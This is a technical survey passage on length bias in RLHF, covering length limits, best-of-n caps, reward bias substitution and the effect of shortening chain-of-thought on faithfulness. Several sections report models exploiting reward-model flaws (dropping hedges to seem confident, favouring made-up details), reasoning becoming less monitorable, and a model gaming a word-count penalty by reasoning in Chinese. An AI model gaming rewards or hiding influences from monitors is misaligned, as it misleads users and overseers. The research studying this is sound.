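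Their proof that the side effects cancel assumes the effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This is reasonable for typos but doubtful for length, because shortening an answer tends to remove details, and lengthening it again may add different ones or only filler. In that case, $\delta$ still mixes length with content.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tests reward models with a similar double rewrite, comparing a rewritten answer with a shortened version of that rewrite. By contrast, Kim, Oh and Lee train on pairs in which only A′ is rewritten and B is the original answer. If GPT-4o-mini also rewrote B at its existing length, both answers would have the side effects of rewriting.

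The researchers checked the rewrites with a classifier that estimates whether two answers have the same meaning. It removed less than 1% of the content-fixed rewrites and about 1% of the length-fixed ones. But they had trained the classifier on those same rewrites, labelling every content-fixed rewrite as equivalent and every length-fixed one as different. It may therefore have learned to recognize which instruction GPT-4o-mini was following, regardless of how well it followed it.

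The published examples are all rewrites of a short answer about a musician's albums. One content-fixed rewrite turns prose into bullet points and adopts a chattier tone, so format and style change along with length. One length-fixed rewrite adds the names of two hit songs, which arguably makes it more informative than the original, yet the training rule treats length-fixed rewrites as the worse answer.

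*DynaCF* (2026) uses rewrites to detect shortcuts in reward models and checks them without relying on labels from the rewriting process. A rewrite must share enough tokens with the original and, in some domains, preserve its numbers. The method shortens a chosen answer only if it is substantially longer than the rejected one, and if no rewrite passes, the original pair keeps its full weight in training. These rules would catch a changed date or a missing figure, but they could miss the loss of an important warning if the rewrite kept all the numbers and most of the words.

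## Limits on the length of sampled outputs

Balancing and matching change the preference data before reinforcement learning begins, whereas a length constraint applies to the outputs that the policy samples during training. The constraint prevents the policy from learning from any output over the length limit, however high its score. A length penalty keeps all the outputs and adjusts their rewards for length, so a long answer can still be favored if its score is high enough.

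Developers enforce such a limit in four ways. Suppose it is 200 tokens and the policy writes an answer of 260.

- Dropping removes the answer from the batch, so the update neither reinforces nor suppresses it.
- Resampling discards the answer and draws new ones until one fits. If a quarter of the policy's answers fit, this takes four draws on average.
- Truncation cuts the answer after 200 tokens and scores the fragment.
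- A fixed-reward rule keeps the answer in the batch but replaces its score with a low constant, such as −1.

The fixed-reward rule is the closest to a length penalty because it changes the reward. But the reward it assigns doesn't depend on the answer's content or how far it exceeds the limit, so an excellent answer of 201 tokens scores the same as one that never ends.

### Length rules in early RLHF work

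Limits on output length are older than the concern about length bias. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive or vividly descriptive style. For the continuations that people would compare, they resampled until a full stop fell between tokens 16 and 24, then cut the text there. During reinforcement learning, instead of resampling, they gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop in that window. For summaries, the policy could write up to 75 tokens and had to produce a line break between tokens 55 and 75.

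Ziegler and colleagues call the full stop a crude stand-in for the end of a sentence, and used it mainly to make the labelers' work easier. The rule still kept length nearly constant, because it limited continuations to between 16 and 24 tokens. On 1,024 passages, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive style and 86% for descriptive style. Length can explain little of these preferences, so they are evidence from human judgments that RLHF can improve text without lengthening it, though the labelers judged style, not helpfulness.

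Giving a fixed reward to outputs that reach the length limit during training has an advantage over resampling them. If resampling replaces all of these outputs before the update, the policy doesn't learn to avoid exceeding the limit.

Stiennon and colleagues defined their task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens. They don't spell out how training enforced this. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the system with open models and noticed that the original model's summaries always stayed under 48 tokens and always finished. They suspect this procedure:

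1. Sample exactly 48 tokens, even if the end-of-text marker comes earlier.
2. Cut the text at the first end-of-text marker.
3. Score the result with the reward model, or give it −1 if there is no marker.

The −1 given to unfinished summaries also replaces a score that would be meaningless, because the reward model learns to score only completed ones. Huang and colleagues add that the end marker must be different from the padding token. Training code usually ignores padding, so a model that uses one token for both never learns to stop.

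A fixed reward for unfinished outputs deters them only if finished outputs usually score higher. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that the original model's outputs had a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the scores were roughly normal, about 16% of those outputs scored below −1, and the policy would have earned a higher reward by leaving them unfinished. In an example from Huang and colleagues, their largest reward model scores an SFT model's finished summary at −3.42, so training with the −1 rule would have favoured an unfinished summary over it. The trained policy's summary of the same post scores 2.87, so the rule becomes a stronger deterrent as the policy improves.

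A limit also doesn't remove the incentive to lengthen answers that are still below it. Stiennon and colleagues' policies wrote summaries near the upper end of the allowed range because labelers preferred the fuller ones. The brevity learned under the limit then carried over to news articles, where it made the summaries worse. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy's news summaries averaged 175 characters, compared with 314 for the news sites' own highlights, and a regression on labelers' ratings associated each extra 100 characters with a gain of 0.87 points on a seven-point scale. The short reference summaries used in supervised training probably contributed, since the SFT model's news summaries were even shorter.

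### Replacing over-long answers in PPO

Singhal and colleagues tested a limit on the length of answers sampled during PPO as a remedy for length bias. They set a reference length close to the SFT model's mean and replaced any answer that exceeded it by more than 24 tokens with another output picked at random from the batch. This gave limits of 124 tokens on WebGPT, 224 on Stack and 74 on RLCD.

On WebGPT, the resulting policy's answers averaged 127 tokens, compared with 230 for ordinary PPO and 100 for the SFT model. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators preferred the policy's answers to ordinary PPO's 48% of the time, which is not significantly different from 50%. The policy kept a little under half of the gain in learned reward. On Stack and RLCD, training failed because the reward did not rise. Reward scaling, which ignores length, did about as well on WebGPT and also succeeded on the other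 two datasets.

The average answer was 127 tokens long, above the limit of 124, so the policy often wrote answers longer than any it was trained on. Dropping over-long answers from training doesn't prevent this, because the policy isn't penalized for writing them.

Singhal and colleagues stopped sampling at 156 tokens in all of their PPO training runs on WebGPT, but this did little to keep answers short. When they let the trained policies write up to 256 tokens, answers from standard PPO averaged 230. They mention no penalty for unfinished answers, and without one, the policy gets little training to stop before the limit.

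### How dropping long answers can stall learning

When reward rises with length, the answers above the limit are mostly the highest-scoring ones. The table shows how a limit of 124 tokens affects an invented batch of six answers. The last three columns give each answer's reward minus the batch's mean reward, a simple version of the advantage.

| Length | Reward | No limit | Long answers dropped | Long answers scored −1 |
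|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | −0.4 | −0.50 | −0.13 | +0.23 |
| 90 | −0.1 | −0.20 | +0.17 | +0.53 |
| 110 | −0.3 | −0.40 | −0.03 | +0.33 |
| 130 | 0.2 | +0.10 | none | −0.37 |
| 160 | 0.5 | +0.40 | none | −0.37 |
| 200 | 0.7 | +0.60 | none | −0.37 |

Dropping answers reduces the largest difference between rewards from 1.1 points to 0.3, so the policy has a much weaker signal to learn from. Replacing the dropped answers with copies of the remaining ones keeps the batch at six but adds no new answers. The best remaining answer scores −0.1, below the policy's current average of 0.1, so the average reward would fall even if the policy learned to write only that answer. A developer watching the reward would conclude that training had failed.

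The fixed reward produces a strong signal, but mostly about length. All three short answers now have positive advantages, including the worst one.

Singhal and colleagues attribute these failures, like those of their length penalty, to PPO's dependence on length. That can't be the whole explanation, because the one successful run was on WebGPT, where reward and length were most closely correlated. On Stack, the limit was only about 10% above the SFT model's mean length, so many answers may have exceeded it from the start. On RLCD, the limit was about 25% above the mean, much the same margin as on WebGPT, but training still failed.

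### Keeping the shortest answers to maths problems

Dropping long answers works better when they are not the highest-scoring ones. In *Sample More to Think Less*, Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025) studied contest problems that one reasoning model solved only some of the time. On 72% of these problems, its longer solutions were more likely to be wrong.

Group Filtered Policy Optimization (GFPO) samples a larger group of answers than usual, for example 16, and trains only on the shortest few. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of the reward over the answers it keeps and gives the rest an advantage of zero. GFPO sets no fixed length limit, since the cut-off depends on the lengths of the answers in each group.

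With the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4-reasoning, GFPO removed 46% to 71% of the length that GRPO had added, without losing accuracy. The reduction in total length is smaller. On the AIME 2025 contest, GRPO had lengthened answers from 10,900 to 14,800 tokens, so removing 46% of the increase still leaves about 13,000. The larger group also matters, since keeping six answers out of eight removed only 1.8% of the increase on the same test. Both GFPO and the GRPO baseline used a reward that already favoured shorter correct answers, so GFPO's reductions came on top of a length penalty.

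A variant that keeps the answers with the most reward per token removed 71% to 85% of the added length. Because rewards in this set-up can be negative, the filter also tends to keep long failures over short ones. A failed answer with a reward of −0.5 gets −0.5 per thousand tokens if it has 1,000 tokens, but −0.05 if it has 10,000. Keeping long failures may help, since training can suppress them only if they stay in the batch.

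Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, 2026) tried GFPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and could not reproduce the original reduction in length. The difference in model size may be the reason, but the result is still a reason to doubt that GFPO reliably shortens outputs.

### Fixed cut-offs on maths problems

In their work on GR³, Li and colleagues also compared ordinary GRPO with training under fixed limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. A correct solution longer than the limit received no reward. Each cell gives the score and the mean length in tokens after 800 training steps.

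| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 41.0, 12,885 | 87.2, 5,788 |
| 4,000-token limit | 32.5, 3,419 | 86.5, 1,438 |
| 8,000-token limit | 34.8, 6,684 | 87.6, 2,918 |

On MATH500, where the problems are easier, the limits cut length by half or more and barely changed the score. On AIME 2024, the same limits lowered the score by 6 to 8.5 points. These results fit Li and colleagues' argument that a fixed limit suppresses reasoning that hard problems need. A fixed penalty also makes no allowance for questions that need longer answers, but a long answer can still earn enough reward to outweigh a penalty, whereas no answer can exceed a limit.

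Shorter reasoning doesn't always lower accuracy, even on hard problems. Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with length penalties of different strengths. The best run scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while training without a penalty gave 19.5% with answers of more than 12,000 tokens. In many of their experiments, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. A limit can therefore help or hurt depending on whether it falls above or below that length, which differs between models and tests.

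Training also depends on how answers that hit the limit are handled. A truncated maths solution usually has no final answer, so an automatic checker marks it wrong, in effect giving it a fixed reward. Some developers instead drop such solutions from training, to avoid penalizing sound reasoning that was cut off. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) tested this on two versions of Qwen3-8B. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, dropping truncated solutions improved accuracy and shortened answers. With a limit of 20,000, most of the benefit disappeared and answers became longer than without dropping.

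With a 20,000-token limit, many of the cut-off outputs were repeating themselves or failing to stop. Dropping them removes the punishment for running too long, which may be why answers got longer. Answers got shorter with an 8,000-token limit, which is harder to explain because dropping cut-off outputs removes a punishment for length there too.

All these results come from mathematics problems with checkable answers, where most of the output tokens are reasoning. Nobody judged whether the answers were helpful. The results show that a single cut-off doesn't suit easy and hard problems equally well, but they can't be used to estimate how much useful detail a 300-token limit would remove from a chat answer.

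### Best-of-n selection under a cap

A length cap can also apply to best-of-n sampling. The system samples n answers, discards those above the cap $L$, and returns the highest-scoring one that remains:

$$y^*=\arg\max_{i:\ \mathrm{len}(y_i)\le L} r(x,y_i)$$

Suppose four sets of instructions for replacing an inner tube have 180, 240, 330 and 410 tokens and score 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. The two shortest leave out steps, the 330-token set is complete, and the longest adds only padding to it. Without a cap, the system returns the padded answer. With a cap of 350 tokens, it returns the complete answer without padding, and with a cap of 250, it returns an incomplete one.

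A strict length cap leaves few sampled answers to choose from. If 30% of a model's answers fit within the cap, a sample of eight contains 2.4 usable answers on average and none about 6% of the time, so the system needs a fallback, such as sampling again.

The cap also changes the distribution of outputs considerably before the reward model scores them. Accepting only the 30% of answers that fit within the cap produces a KL divergence of $-\log 0.3$, or about 1.2, from the model's original distribution. Best-of-8 sampling produces about the same divergence, according to the formula Stiennon and colleagues use for best-of-n, $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$.

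Singhal and colleagues include a baseline that samples eight answers from the SFT model and keeps the longest. This is the opposite of limiting length, so it can serve as a control. For the win rates, simulated annotators compare answers with the SFT model's ordinary ones.

| Dataset | Mean tokens, ordinary → longest of eight | Win rate of the longest |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 141 | 48% |
| Stack | 203 → 249 | 57% |
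| RLCD | 59 → 117 | 52% |

Since extra length alone brought no significant gain on WebGPT or RLCD, a cap that only made answers shorter might lose few wins on those datasets. On Stack, the longest answers won nearly as often as ordinary PPO's did, either because technical answers benefit from extra length or because the judges favoured longer answers there. The control doesn't show that capped best-of-n is harmless, because when answers are selected by learned scores, a length cap also removes high-scoring ones.

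Developers can set the cap from the samples themselves. *SEER* (2025), a method for shortening reasoning, first uses best-of-n sampling and removes invalid outputs, such as code that fails its tests. It then discards any remaining sample whose reasoning is longer than the median plus the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. For samples of 200, 220, 240, 260 and 900 tokens, the median is 240, while the outlier raises the mean to 364. The deviation is 20, so the cut-off is 260 and only the 900-token sample is discarded. If lengths are distributed symmetrically around the median, this rule discards about a quarter of the samples, even when all of them are short.

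No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to apply a length cap to best-of-n or rejection sampling on chat prompts and measure helpfulness. The nearest work changes the reward model or the evaluation instead. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* used best-of-n without a cap and scored answers with a length-corrected reward model. With Qwen2.5-7B, the chosen answers were longer than those chosen with *ODIN*'s reward model, but they had a higher length-controlled win rate. A cap tight enough to match *ODIN*'s lengths might have removed some of those better answers.

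*reWordBench* (2025) compared best-of-n answers chosen by two reward models, one trained to score reworded answers consistently. To check that length wasn't deciding the result, the comparison was limited to pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. Llama-3-70B, as judge, preferred the consistent model's choices in 58% of these pairs on one set of prompts and 57% on another. When the researchers used the reward models' selections to train policies, the figure was 52%. With only 100 to 250 pairs in each comparison, the 52% could easily be a tie.

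## What else changes when length is suppressed

A length correction can shorten answers but also change them in other ways. Reward models have several biases, so when training can no longer raise the reward by adding text, it may raise it through another feature that the reward model overvalues. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. For example, deleting "I'm not certain, but" shortens an answer and may also raise its score because the answer now sounds more confident.

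### Sorting the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a policy trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check for changes in true quality and in unwanted features other than length.

| True quality | No other unwanted feature moved | Another unwanted feature moved |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stayed the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
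| Fell | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Suppose a correction cuts repair instructions from 300 tokens to 200. If it removes only padding and the instructions become more useful, it succeeded. If it removes necessary steps and changes nothing else, it overcorrected. If the new instructions are less reliable and also present guesses as facts, it caused a harmful substitution. A correction that halves the length at equal quality counts as having no effect, unless brevity is counted as part of quality.

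Published results rarely show which column applies. Bu and colleagues' length-balanced policy lost to the ordinary policy, which looks like overcorrection. But they didn't measure other unwanted features, so substitution is also possible.

### The confidence experiment

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four models with different random seeds at each setting. Each run lasted 600 steps, with answers capped at 256 tokens.

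These are strong penalties. At $\lambda=8$, ten extra tokens lower the reward by 0.8 points, so on the Bradley-Terry scale the longer answer needs a 69% chance of winning before the penalty to tie after it. Fifty extra tokens lower the reward by 4 points, which raises the required chance to 98%.

The researchers then gave each model 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general knowledge test without answer options. Each model had to give an answer and the probability that the answer was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answer matched the reference. They also gave each model 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

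Two of the measures below describe how well stated confidence matches accuracy. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by stated confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The last row gives the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after a user questioned them, a common measure of sycophancy.

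| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

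With a length penalty of $\lambda=8$, answers were 17% shorter than with no penalty, and MMLU accuracy held steady. On TriviaQA, however, the models answered correctly less often, and their stated confidence was higher and less informative. All three changes were statistically significant. Sycophancy showed no clear trend.

The runs with $\lambda=0$ used the same reward model, prompts and algorithm as the runs with $\lambda=8$, and left accuracy, confidence and calibration about where they had been before training. The damage at $\lambda=8$ therefore came from adding the length penalty.

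The length penalty increased overconfidence mostly by lowering accuracy. Mean stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without a penalty and by 0.43 at $\lambda=8$, because accuracy fell by 0.15 and confidence rose by 0.04. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52. Each run used 1,000 questions, so much of that width must come from differences between the four seeds.

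The middle setting, $\lambda=4$, is arguably closer to what a developer would want. It roughly undid the growth in length from training, with answers averaging 188 tokens, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or within the margin of error. Clear harm appeared only when the penalty made answers much shorter than they were originally. However, four seeds are too few to show that $\lambda=4$ was harmless.

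### Why hedges might go first

Lamparth and colleagues explain the rise in confidence with several earlier findings. Models tend to write longer answers when they are uncertain, because they add qualifications and alternatives. Reward models tend to favour confident wording, and Fein and colleagues found that these models can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. Removing a hedge can therefore raise the score and reduce the length penalty, whereas removing a useful fact reduces the penalty but may also lower the score.

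Suppose a model answers a history question with a date and adds 15 tokens saying that it isn't sure. At $\lambda=8$, the length penalty on those tokens is 1.2 points. If the reward model also scores the answer 0.3 points higher without the hedge, deleting the hedge raises the total reward by 1.5 points, even if the date is wrong.

This mechanism is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The researchers did not count hedges or check whether the reward model favoured confidence in the trained models' own answers. They also counted any change in an unwanted feature as substitution, whether or not it earned reward. Stated confidence could have risen as a by-product of other changes to the model.

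The mechanism explains the loss of accuracy less well. Trivia answers are usually a name or a few words, so they contain little hedging to cut, and deleting a hedge does not turn a right answer into a wrong one. The steady MMLU score is evidence against general damage to the models, but choosing among four options is easier than recalling an answer, so the test could miss a loss of recall. The models may also have declined to answer more often, which the researchers consider unlikely but did not measure.

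Other evidence suggests that a length penalty doesn't always push models toward overconfidence. Miao and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, retested Singhal and colleagues' PPO penalty on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, still fell late in training, and the faulty answers were over-cautious refusals, nearly the opposite of overconfidence. Miao and colleagues showed these refusals through examples and did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalized policy.

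Suppressing length may also affect sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjustment for the model and the prompt, answers that a model judge classed as endorsing the user's conduct were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement. But the researchers found no reliable link with length when they measured endorsement using the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts, and sycophancy did not clearly change in their own training runs.

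The experiment covers one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The researchers chose in advance which side effects to measure. That guards against searching dozens of features for one that changed, but they could have missed changes in tone, formatting or refusals. An independent audit they cite found that the same reward model favoured triple spaces between words and made-up supporting details, so the policy had other faults to exploit.

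Nobody judged whether the shorter chat answers were more helpful, either. Lamparth and colleagues use trivia accuracy as a proxy for true quality, which suits their question about factual reliability, but a user who mostly wants help with emails might prefer the model trained with $\lambda=8$.

### Why a fixed test set can't rule out substitution

Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no such test can always distinguish success from overcorrection or substitution, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

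In their proof, answers have three features: length, another unwanted feature such as confidence, and true quality. The original reward is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1 in the starting model's answers. Removing length from the reward then changes the trained policy's average for another feature $j$ by

$$\Delta_j=-\frac{\rho_j}{\beta}$$

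where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between length and that feature in the starting model's answers, and $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. If a model's longer answers tend to be better, rewarding length was indirectly rewarding quality, so removing the length reward lowers quality. If its shorter answers tend to be more confident, removing the length reward raises confidence.

The table applies the formula with $\beta=1$. It follows the structure of the proof, with the numbers adapted so that whenever confidence changes, it rises, as in the experiment.

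| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four cases use the same reward model, correction and test answers, so every score computed from those answers is also the same. Adding more answers of the same kind doesn't help tell the cases apart, because they differ only in what the starting model tends to write, which the test set doesn't contain.

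Testing the trained policies can distinguish the four cases because it measures the outcomes directly. A second theorem proves this, but it nearly restates the definitions, since someone who knows how quality and every unwanted feature changed can look up the result in the first table. In practice, nobody has a perfect measure of quality or a complete list of unwanted features, so a developer can at best conclude that no substitution occurred among the features they measured.

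The impossibility result has an exception when the test answers come from the starting model and $\beta$ is known. An evaluator can then estimate the trained policy's behaviour by giving more weight to the answers that training would make more likely. This works poorly when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

Fixed tests still partly predict how a reward model will perform in use. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models, in which accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with results under PPO. A developer can reasonably use such a benchmark to discard poor reward models, but can't tell from a good score how a particular correction will affect a particular policy.

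A length correction can appear to work when answers to different prompts are pooled, yet show no improvement among answers to the same prompt. One published method fits a curve to reward against length across many answers and subtracts it from the scores. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models and used each to choose the best of 64 answers to every prompt. Across all the AlpacaEval answers, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

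The second figure is the relevant one because best-of-n sampling only compares answers to the same prompt. The pooled correlation also reflects differences between prompts, such as hard questions getting both longer answers and lower scores. A model compared the answers chosen by the corrected reward models with those chosen by the uncorrected ones. The corrected choices had a length-controlled win rate below 50% for two reward models, above 50% for two and even for one, and none of the differences exceeded two points. On school maths, the accuracy of one reward model's choices fell from 71.5% to 67.9% after correction.

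A method by Fein and colleagues, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal activations, did better in the same test. Its win rate was above 50% for four of the five reward models, but 46.2% for the fifth. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both studies, so an outside replication would be useful.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, most of which dealt at least partly with length. None reported enough evidence to show a clean success.

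| Evidence | Number of works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but the work did not track enough other features | 12 |
| No separate measure of the correction's effect on the trained policy's quality | 13 |

The first group includes the length-balancing tests by Singhal and colleagues and by Bu and colleagues. For two of the five, the only evidence of failure is the best-of-64 test above. The second group includes *ODIN* and the prompt-dependent reward of Bu and colleagues. A few works in that group reported length or refusals, but no work in the survey measured how confident the trained policy's answers were.

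These counts show a gap in the evidence and don't imply that most corrections fail. The researchers developed their standard after nearly all of these works had appeared, and the standard is demanding. Many developers would accept a method that makes answers clearly better and slightly more confident, but it would count as a contaminated success under this standard. The best-of-64 test doesn't meet the standard either, because it didn't track confidence or sycophancy in the chosen answers.

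Before relying on a length correction, a developer can test it with little compute by running best-of-n sampling or a short training run on two different starting models, tracking length, confidence and sycophancy alongside quality. If quality falls, the developer can repeat the run with weaker versions of the correction to help find the reason. If a weaker version improves quality, the original was probably too strong. If none does, the extra length probably contained information that people valued.

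### Penalizing the length of reasoning

Length penalties seem to have milder side effects when they apply to reasoning about maths problems. In a two-week student project in early 2026, two researchers trained small reasoning models with the reward

$$R=\text{correct}\times\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

where "correct" is 1 or 0, and $z$ is the response's length in standard deviations above or below the mean of the correct responses in its group. With $\alpha=0.4$, a correct response of average length earns 0.80, one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.71, and a wrong response earns 0 however short it is.

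The researchers tested whether the models' reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. A model judge checked whether the written reasoning relied openly on the hint. The reasoning did so more often after training with the penalty, and the increase was larger when the reasoning had shrunk more. The effect also appeared when comparing responses of equal length, so shorter reasoning alone didn't explain it.

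The observed side effects were mostly shortcuts. When asked to count spelling mistakes in a long text, one model sometimes checked whole paragraphs instead of single words, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 84%. When asked to return a complete program after a small change, it often left out code that didn't need changing. On 100 ordinary chat prompts, a model judge found no notable change in confident falsehoods or in how much information the answers gave.

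These results don't contradict the confidence experiment, because the training differed. In the maths training, a program checked the answers, so the policy couldn't earn reward by sounding sure, and brevity never made up for an error. In the chat experiment, a reward model supplied the score, and the penalty applied to every answer, right or wrong. Shortening the reasoning can also remove repeated checks without changing the final answer, but in a chat answer without separate reasoning, the penalty directly shortens what the user reads.

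A broader test found more harm from shortening reasoning. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition maths problems. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) The first method cut responses off at a fixed limit, the second put a target length in the prompt and penalized departures from it, and the third compared each response's length with the lengths of other responses to the same problem. They used three target lengths for the second method, which gave five trained versions of each model, or 15 in total, to compare with the originals.

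Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness by asking other models to predict the trained model's answer to a related question, first without and then with its reasoning on the original question. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning provided:

$$\text{score}=\frac{a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}}{1-a_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the reasoning and 79% with it, the score is $0.09/0.30$, or 30%. Training lowered this score significantly in 11 of the 15 versions. In one model, reasoning became about 70% shorter and the score fell from 38.4% to about 21%. In another, reasoning became 65% shorter and the score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

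The score fell mainly because the trained models answered the same question less consistently, and no explanation can fully predict answers that vary. Changes in the score correlated at 0.87 with changes in consistency, but only at 0.46 with changes in reasoning length. On a diabetes prediction task, one original model based its answers almost entirely on the patient's glucose level, which was also the deciding factor in its stated reasoning. After training, its reasoning still emphasized glucose, but its answers no longer reliably followed the glucose level.

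The student project's measure is closer to what Lewis-Lim and colleagues call monitorability, meaning whether someone reading only the reasoning can tell that an outside influence changed the answer. Monitorability mostly persisted when the reasoning was shortened. When the influence was a user's opinions, the monitoring score (1 is perfect) fell by no more than 0.08, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. But when the influence was a misleading remark in a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a certain answer, the shortest target length lowered the score by more than 0.2 in all three models.

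Heavy shortening made the misleading remark's influence harder to see in the reasoning. In one model, the share of influenced answers whose reasoning seemed to ignore the remark rose from 6% to 40%. In another, the reasoning more often mentioned the remark only as agreeing with a medical argument, so the remark no longer looked like the cause of the answer. The amount of shortening relative to the original model predicted this effect better than the final length did.

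The student project found an improvement even after stronger shortening, so compression alone can't explain the difference. In the broader test, the method with target lengths lost the most, possibly in part because its penalty also applied to wrong answers. Neither study measured stated confidence on open questions, so neither shows whether reasoning models would avoid the problem found in the chat experiment.

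Even a penalty on reasoning can have an unexpected effect if it measures length badly. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite work by MacDermott and colleagues (2025) in which a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, but models learned to reason in Chinese. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a simple word counter would probably have counted very few words.
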